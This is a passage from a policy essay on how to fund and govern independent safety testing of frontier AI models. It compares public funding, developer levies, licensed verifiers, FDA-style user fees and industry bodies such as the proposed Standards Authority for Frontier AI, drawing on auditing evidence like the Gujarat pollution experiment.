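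British taxpayers therefore paid to find faults in American products, and customers everywhere are safer as a result. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to use it. The United States gets much of this benefit without paying, as economists would expect when governments can free ride on each other. Britain gets something in return, including early access to models that British companies don't make.

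When the European Commission tests a model itself, the EU's budget presumably covers the cost, since the AI Act creates no fee for testing.

### H.R. 9363

In the United States, the main proposal to expand CAISSI is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is the version the committee considered in June. It would establish the centre in law, rename it again, and authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

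The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, considers that amount too small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISSI needed. Transformer also cites as a reason a House rule that capped funding for the centre in such bills at $20 million. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

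Obernolte's figure is in line with the one detailed estimate. The Federation of American Scientists put the running costs of the enlarged centre it proposed at $67 million to $155 million a year, excluding setup costs. The estimate dates from mid-2025, and the price of testing agents has probably changed since. It also covers basic research and advising the president during emergencies, so a centre that only tested models could cost less to run.

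Under the bill, developers would submit models under voluntary agreements, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. No government body could use what a developer shared with the centre to regulate the related activity. A regulator could therefore learn from a taxpayer-funded test that a model was dangerous and be unable to use the developer's own information against the developer. These terms would make developers more willing to cooperate, but they would also make the evidence less useful for regulation, which might be the best reason to pay for it.

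Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the AI bills its committees had approved. Obernolte suggested combining them into one bill for a vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the wider package before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The package would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

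If they fail, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That may not hurt CAISSI's budget, since the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. The harder disagreement is over another part of the package, which would override many state AI laws.

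### The case for paying through taxes

Taxation is the textbook way to pay for a public good, because nobody can avoid contributing by waiting for others to pay. A government could use tax revenue to fund the $4 million test described earlier. The five developers would not fund it even jointly, because it was worth only $700,000 to each of them.

Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising the money adds to the cost of the test. If each dollar of tax costs the economy $1.30, the test costs $5.2 million, which is still well below its total value of $13.5 million.

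Tax funding also lets officials choose tests that developers would rather avoid. An agency that depends on developers for its income might hesitate to test whether safeguards are failing across the whole industry, because developers have product launches to protect.

Public funding means that the public pays for testing that benefits some very rich companies. In this example, developers would receive $3.5 million worth of information for free. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI's interest in the outcome doesn't make the request wrong, and a fee on developers could recover some of the cost.

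However large its budget, CAISSI would still need developers' consent to test unreleased AI models, because they aren't for sale. The ABC News report compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. But that agency can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer.

### Yearly budgets and government pay

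Congress normally decides each year how much an agency may spend, and it often decides late. The 2027 fiscal year began in October 2026. At the start of December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the totals for defence and other spending, and they faced a possible government shutdown on 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

Year-to-year funding poorly suits tests that take longer than a year to build. DualChem, the secret chemistry test, appeared 20 months after Scale AI and CAISSI announced their partnership. An agency that can't count on next year's money has reason to choose quick tests over trials or benchmarks that would last longer. The $10 million technology loan helps for two years but doesn't solve this problem.

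Pay is probably a bigger obstacle. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay up to 15 experts outside the normal scale, but no more than the vice president's salary. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too. The wider House draft would also have allowed salaries above the usual limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A few better-paid experts would still make a big difference at an agency as small as CAISSI, and some researchers will accept less money for public service. CAISSI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

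Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told Congress that the government needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays would keep the agency's knowledge current, but a tester who expects to return to industry in two years may not want to anger a future employer. This solution to the pay problem could therefore weaken the independence that public funding is supposed to provide.

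### Political control

In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally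 to a White House office.

Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, because the public gains little from evidence that nobody in power reads. CAISSI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

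Britain's AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, yet it has kept testing and publishing. This also suggests that closeness to power isn't the main problem. It is more worrying that the White House could remove a CAISSI director within days, apparently in part because of his former employer. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result, but this is hard to check because CAISSI has stopped publishing.

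H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder for a future administration to abolish by establishing it in law. But the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns.

### Moving the work to a research centre

A federally funded research and development centre could solve some of these problems. A university, non-profit or company runs such a centre under a long-term contract with a government agency. The best known is probably the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. The staff aren't civil servants, so the centre can pay them more.

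The Federation of American Scientists has made two such proposals. One, a plan for a National AI Laboratory, would create a new centre for the Commerce Department. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the plan cites the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

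That comparison may be too optimistic, because the institute spends about $186,000 per person, while AVERI budgeted about $464,000. At AVERI's rate, $130 million would pay for about 280 people, which would still be a very large group of AI testers.

The October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have existing centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, assess models under Executive Order 14409. Their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on developers for income. They also have secure facilities and work with the defence and intelligence agencies that the order puts in charge.

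Using existing centres would be faster, since new ones have recently taken about 18 months to set up. But according to the plan for a new laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence and doesn't provide the comprehensive testing of frontier models that the Commerce Department needs. The existing centres are therefore a sensible choice for the order's narrow subject, cyber capabilities, but would be a weaker one for studying whether chatbots help novices with biology.

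A research centre would also give testers some independence from politicians, because the White House couldn't dismiss its director as easily as it dismissed Burns. But the sponsoring agency would still set the centre's goals and decide whether to renew its contract, and the Energy Department's closer oversight of its own centres has led to complaints of micromanagement. Congress would also still have to fund the centre, so it would help more with CAISI's hiring problem than with its budget.

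## Fees and pooled funds: taking developers' money without letting them choose the tester

Several proposals would charge developers for testing because they profit from the models and have much more money than the government's testing agencies. But a company that pays for a test may also influence what the tester reports.

### When a company hires its own tester

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, it ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client, as Koivula and Tlaie recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Enron collapsed, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

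Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar conflict when the borrowers they rate pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

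A simple model shows when a tester has a reason to soften a report. Let V be the value of a client's future business, and d the amount by which an honest but unwelcome report raises the chance of losing it. Let p be the chance that someone discovers a softened report, and L what the discovery would cost the tester. Softening the report pays if

dV > pL

Suppose the client's future business is worth $5 million to the tester, and an unwelcome report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the tester $2 million on average. If getting caught hiding bad results would cost the tester $20 million, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 10% to keep the tester honest. That chance may be much lower for tests of rare disasters, because a model can be dangerous for years before anything happens.

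Testers needn't make this calculation consciously. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Some AI testers avoid the problem by refusing developers' money. METR takes no funding from AI companies and, unlike AVERI, turns away donations from employees of frontier developers. It gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR uses large amounts of free model access from developers, and few testers can rely on donors as it does.

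In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and it doesn't specify how to fund the evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with several outside assessors. Unless those contracts include unusual protections, OpenAI will be choosing and paying the people who judge its models.

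### Four decisions in one contract

A company that hires a tester usually pays for the test, agrees the price, picks the tester and receives the report. A law or a fund could have the company still pay, but let someone else set the price, pick the tester and receive the report.

The power to choose the tester probably matters most, because a company can use it to replace anyone who finds too many problems. A company that sets the fee can reward a friendly tester with a larger contract, or pay too little for anyone to do the work properly. A company that sees the report before the regulator can press for changes.

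Paying for a test matters less than choosing the tester. Paying for its hygiene inspection gives a restaurant little influence over an inspector whom the city chose and whose wages don't depend on the result.

Most auditing reforms have let companies keep choosing their own auditors. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront, but a borrower could still take its next bond to another agency. In 2013, audited companies hired their auditors directly in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

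### The Gujarat experiment

They therefore tested such a market themselves, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their air and water pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

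Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, while plants under the old rules reported paying about $480. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, and the least accurate quarter of auditors earned a third less than the most accurate half.

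In terms of the model above, random assignment brought d close to zero, because a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor. The rechecks raised p, and paying auditors for accuracy raised L. The flat fee was high enough to cover an honest auditor's costs.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while rechecks showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, false passes across all pollutants fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the reform changed how firms behaved and didn't simply attract more honest ones.

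About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed either, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

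Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got every part. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but they didn't randomise that change separately. They also warn that the effects might have faded after two years if the colleges had started colluding with the auditors.

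### From factories to AI developers

The experiment's main lesson, that testers report more honestly when their clients can't dismiss them and someone checks their work, probably applies to AI. The experiment also casts doubt on two weaker remedies. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve a plant and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licences, but false reporting was still widespread.

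But the details are much harder to copy for a handful of AI developers. The researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas AI has only a few established outside testers, and they specialise. Randomly assigning SecureBio to test a model's hacking ability would be independent but not very useful. If only two groups can do a particular test, a developer can also guess which testers it needs to please.

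Regular reassignment also has a drawback. METR's researchers need time to learn how Anthropic's internal systems work, and a new tester would have to learn them from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields like this.

The small number of reports also weakens random rechecks. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, a team with 15 plants would have only about a 4% chance of avoiding rechecks entirely. At the same rate, an AI tester that writes four reports a year would have a 41% chance. Bringing that down to 4% would require rechecking more than half of its reports. Repeating a few tests from every report would be more practical, though the developer would have to keep the original version of the model available.

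A deeper problem is that AI testing lacks the legal limit and standard method of measurement that pollution testing has. An AI tester has to decide what to look for, so it can please a client without falsifying anything, by choosing an easy benchmark or giving the model too little computing power to show what it can do. Someone who repeats that test will get the same reassuring result. Rechecks of AI tests would therefore also have to review which tests the tester chose.

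The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but between a quarter and a third of the plants in the experiment still filed no report in a given year. Assigning AI testers neutrally will achieve little if a developer can refuse the tester it is assigned.

Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central pool themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether companies will pay into one. It is still good evidence for separating testers from the companies they test.

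### A levy on capital spending

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that leading AI developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the testers. The fund could also accept donations. The Frontier Model Forum, a group the developers set up, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money, but an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

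They expected each large company to contribute about $10 million to $50 million, based on annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has grown a great deal since then. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has planned up to $205 billion for 2026, according to Fortune. The levy on that amount would be

0.05% × $205 billion ≈ $103 million

This is about ten times what Congress gives CAISSI in a year, and it would pay for 25 tests at $4 million each. The figure is an upper bound, because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and serve cloud customers. If a fifth of the spending counted as AI development, the contribution would be about $20 million.

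Capital spending is an awkward basis for a levy. Alphabet would have an incentive to classify a new data centre as serving something other than AI. A developer that rents computing power would pay less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous, because rent is normally a running cost.

A definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would avoid the second problem. It counts all spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it in its accounts. The bill uses this figure only to decide which developers it covers, but a levy could be based on it too. The bill's strictest duties begin at $10 billion of such spending over three years, and a 0.05% levy on that amount would raise $5 million.

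A fixed percentage prevents developers from cutting their contributions after a bad report. But the fund's income would depend on how much the industry planned to invest rather than how much testing was needed. If companies built fewer data centres in a bad year, the fund would shrink even if their latest models were more dangerous.

Pooling the money would also make testers dependent on the fund instead of on individual developers. This is an improvement as long as the fund's managers don't mind bad news, so it matters who appoints them and whether contributors can leave. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate testers, create a protected channel for reporting interference, and punish companies that retaliate. They would also have the fund approve evaluation methods, which could keep out careless work but might make it harder to get money for an unfamiliar test that turned out to be better.

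### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo, 2026) in July 2026. It would require two kinds of outside review. The developer would hire the reviewer for both, and the bill has no pooled fund.

The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer and the auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and payment couldn't depend on the audit's results.

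Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization". These verifiers would judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were good enough and report at least every six months. They would need a licence from a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would write the rules on their conflicts of interest and on how they disclose their funding.

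The bill sensibly requires a verifier to send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The under secretary can also order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the rechecks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require any regular number of these assessments.

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved had inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct. This protection removes one of the penalties for carelessness, though few organisations might accept the work without it.

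The main weakness is that a developer could choose the most lenient licensed verifier, and nothing in the bill stops it from switching after a harsh report. If six developers qualify and three verifiers have two clients each, a verifier that loses one client loses half its income from this work. A Gujarat audit team with 15 plants of equal value would have lost less than 7% by losing one. Duflo and colleagues note that a concentrated market can also make auditors more careful of their reputations, but they think recent American experience shows this isn't enough.

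Congress could fix much of this with a small change. The under secretary already has to license the verifiers, and could also assign them to developers and set their fees, which developers would still pay.

| | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who picks the tester | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private audit | The tested company | The company and the tester | The tested company | Usually the company first |
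| Gujarat experiment | A pool raised by researchers | The researchers | The researchers, at random | The plant and the regulator |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | A fixed percentage of spending | The fund | Not specified |
| House bill's verifiers | The developer | The developer and the verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer and the government together |

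The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena reported that it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Like H.R. 9363, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but expects divided government to make their timing and scope hard to predict. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, which might prompt later changes.

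### Why optional fees bring back free riding

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further than the House bill on the choice of tester, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. It recommends this over testing by an independent agency, partly on the expectation that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken federal agencies' independence and expertise. Industry fees would fund the auditors, but developers could choose whether to take part.

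The earlier example of a $4 million test, worth $1 million to each of five developers, shows the problem with optional fees. If all five join, each pays $800,000 and gains $200,000 overall. If one stays out and the other four still fund the test, they pay $1 million each and gain nothing overall, while the fifth gets the same $1 million benefit without paying. Every developer would therefore like to be the only one that stays out. But if two stay out, the other three would have to pay about $1.33 million each, more than the test is worth to them, so nobody would fund it.

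Koivula and Tlaie's fund has the same weakness, since they ask developers to commit to it and don't propose a law requiring payment.

However, some of a clearinghouse's benefits would go only to developers that join. An audit by a neutral tester, for example, might help a developer win cautious customers or get cheaper insurance. Optional fees could therefore pay for audits of particular models, but they are less likely to pay for new methods or research on general risks, which developers could use without joining.

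The developers that stay out may also be the ones that most need testing. A company that expects a good report has more reason to buy one than a company that suspects its safeguards are weak. Customers might treat a missing audit as a bad sign, but only if they have heard of the clearinghouse and have similar products to choose from.

The freedom to leave also undermines neutral assignment. A developer that can't reject its auditor can still threaten to leave the clearinghouse and stop paying fees. If five developers pay equal fees, the clearinghouse loses a fifth of its fee income when one leaves. Its managers would therefore have a reason to avoid assigning auditors known for harsh reports, even if every auditor were honest.

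One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only if all five developers sign. A developer that refused would then get no test instead of a free one, so each would do better by signing. This works only if every developer values the test at more than its share of the cost.

The most direct way to make developers contribute is a compulsory levy, though foreign developers outside the government's reach could still use whatever the testers published without paying. A self-regulatory body such as FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, can also require its members to pay. A government could also encourage developers to join by offering members something valuable, such as permission to sell to federal agencies.

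### Three decades of drug-review fees

American drug companies have paid for the review of their products since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the money and in return commits to performance goals, including review deadlines. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

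The law authorises one fee for an application and another for certain products already approved. The FDA announces the rates each year, as in its *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. The fee for an application that includes clinical data is more than $4 million. Fees now cover well over half the cost of reviewing drugs, and taxpayers cover most of the rest.

BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, stresses that the fees add to public funding rather than replace it, and that they don't lower safety standards. The first claim has some legal support, since the FDA can collect and spend the fees each year only if it meets certain conditions, including a minimum level of public funding.

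American Action Forum's *Primer* credits the successive fee agreements with making review times shorter and more predictable. Companies have good reason to like the bargain. A drug that earns $1 billion a year brings in almost $3 million a day, so getting approval two days sooner covers the application fee.

The evidence on safety is mixed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to need a serious new warning or leave the market for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed some of the data. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both findings could be right, because faster reviews can benefit patients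 overall even if reviewers make more mistakes when a deadline is close.

The fees give individual companies little influence over their own reviews. A company can't choose its reviewer, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the FDA negotiates the performance goals with it before each renewal, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains. Patient groups and others who don't pay the fees can only comment.

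The current programme expires on 30 September 2027, and the next agreements are due in Congress by 15 January. If Congress let the programme lapse, the FDA would lose most of its money for reviewing drugs, so it has a strong reason to reach an agreement that the industry will support.

The fees that drug companies pay their regulator are a better precedent for funding an AI regulator than for funding AI tests. Drug companies pay for and run their own clinical trials, and the fees pay the officials who examine the results. A similar fee could pay CAISSI's staff to check developers' evaluations, but it wouldn't produce a test that no developer wanted to run. The charges in New York's RAISE Act have the same limitation.

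Drug companies also get something valuable for their fees, because they can't sell a new drug without FDA approval. American AI developers generally don't need approval to release a model, so they have less reason to accept a fee. If Congress gave CAISI the power to block releases, developers might be willing to pay to avoid a queue. They would also want deadlines, and OpenAI's blueprint already includes one.

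A developer racing a rival cares about every day of delay, so the pressure on CAISSI's testers could be greater than on drug reviewers. Congress could limit that pressure by setting the fee in permanent law, so that the agency wouldn't need the industry's support every five years. Congress could also write the performance goals itself and include some unrelated to speed, such as a minimum number of repeated runs for each test.

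## Testing bodies run by the industry

Developers could set up a testing body themselves without waiting for Congress to create a levy. They could run it as a club whose members split the cost and get a benefit that outsiders don't. That benefit might be access to the results, or standing with customers and insurers if they come to expect the club's approval.

### When a club can pay for tests

Let v be the value of the club's results to one developer, and λ the share of that value the developer would get without joining, for example by reading what the club publishes. Let s be the value of the standing that only members have, and f the membership fee. If the club will run its tests either way, a developer gains by joining when

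(1 − λ)v + s > f

In the earlier example, five developers each paid $800,000 towards a test that was worth $1 million to each of them. If standing is worth nothing, a developer will join only if outsiders get less than a fifth of the results' value. Standing has to be worth more than $300,000 if outsiders get half of that value, and more than $800,000 if the club publishes everything.

A club can therefore share its findings with the public and still cover its costs, but only if its approval is valuable. Members also want that approval to be easy to get. Suppose a hard test would cost each member $50 million, mostly in delays, and an easy one $1 million. If customers can't tell the tests apart, approval might be worth $20 million to a member either way. Each member would gain $19 million from the easy test and lose $30 million on the hard one.

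If customers could tell a hard test from an easy one, they might ignore the easy test and value the hard one enough to make passing it worth $60 million. Members would then choose the hard test. But few customers can judge a test for biological weapons risks, so a club probably needs a government or another outside expert to check its standards.

Members might also choose tests that are hard mainly for their rivals. A rule requiring every developer to employ a large security team would cost Google very little but could keep a start-up out of the market.

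### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it. Most firms that deal with the public must belong to it by law, so they can't free ride by staying out. In the formula, s is very large because a broker that refused to join would have to close.

FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees financial markets. The SEC in effect contracts out the supervision of brokers, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains. But the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, which makes it harder for members to write rules that suit only themselves.

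FINRA's board includes people from the industry, but public governors must outnumber them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would soon have such information, and foreign spies would want it. Its members would have to pay for much stronger security than FINRA needs.

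### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants a similar body for AI. He was the company's chief executive when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He stepped back in August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Hassabis's standards body would decide which models count as frontier models by their benchmark scores. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States. He expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

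The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every three months. It would consult developers on the first tests but later build its own held-out tests, which would address one way members could make testing easy for themselves.

Thirty days is much longer than the week SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, but it is still too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which ran from June to August. So the body would have to run such trials on older models and estimate how much the newest one differed.

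Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, to hold most of the board's seats. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have representatives. He told Axios that developers would see the "frontier" label as prestigious, which would encourage them to take part.

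The prestige of this label would be a weak reason to join. A developer would earn it by building a capable model rather than a safe one, and public benchmarks would show which models were among the best, including those never submitted for testing. A label for models that had passed the safety tests would give developers a better reason to pay.

TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed the plan within a day. Supporters think an industry body could start sooner and know more than a government agency. Hassabis wanted the industry body running by the end of the year, while the bill to expand CAISSI has been waiting for a full House vote since June. An industry body could also pay industry salaries, which CAISSI can't.

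These are advantages, but a fast start depends on voluntary membership. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants the rules to cover every frontier model, whatever its country, without explaining how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. The United States could keep an untested model out of its market, but it couldn't recall one whose weights the developer had already published.

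### A White House plan that stalled

The Trump administration was considering a similar body, an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and in July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear how the regulator would be funded, which tests it would require and what the SEC would do.

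A regulator under the SEC could have made membership compulsory, as FINRA's is, if Congress had given it the power. But the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same events, 李 blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

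SEC oversight might also have provided less independence than it seems to. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June. The president could therefore pressure an AI regulator through the officials above it, even if he couldn't dismiss its board himself.

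### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to go ahead with a standards body without the government. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that their working group had been meeting since July, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the leading developers had to create the body even if Washington didn't support it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

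Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but as of early December neither the companies nor a major news organisation had confirmed it, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan.

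SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and define what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. Stan notes that the companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without any, members could ignore a demanding standard.

The companies are still considering whether SAFA should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some members of the working group want SAFA to supplement CAISSI's tests because they doubt that CAISSI has enough money and expertise for the hardest ones. 李 reports that the group had not decided how to divide the work between SAFA and CAISSI.

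This decision will largely determine whether SAFA adds to the available evidence. A body that only writes standards would make developers' results easier to compare, but each developer would still have to run or commission its own tests. A body that ran tests could spread their cost across its members and publish findings that no single developer would have paid for.

It would also need a much larger budget. SAFA's budget and the way its members would split it aren't public. If it cost $100 million a year, the amount Representative Obernolte wanted for CAISSI, three equal members would pay about $33 million each. If one left, the other two would have to pay $50 million each or cut the testing. A threat to leave would therefore be even more powerful than in the clearinghouse with optional fees.

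Meta is the most prominent developer to reject this kind of coordination. Zuckerberg thinks that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no public or private body should govern the whole industry. Meta and many open-source developers aren't expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, but they could be included later if their models became capable enough.

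Meta would benefit from SAFA anyway if SAFA published its methods, or if its work prevented an accident that would have led to stricter rules for everyone. That would be free riding in the economic sense, even if Meta sincerely objects to the plan. SAFA's members would also remain exposed to Meta's mistakes, since a disaster caused by any developer could damage public trust in all of them.

Other critics fear that SAFA would exclude competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has an interest in the argument, but the risk is real. If cautious customers began to insist on SAFA's approval, its founders would set the terms on which smaller rivals could sell to those customers.

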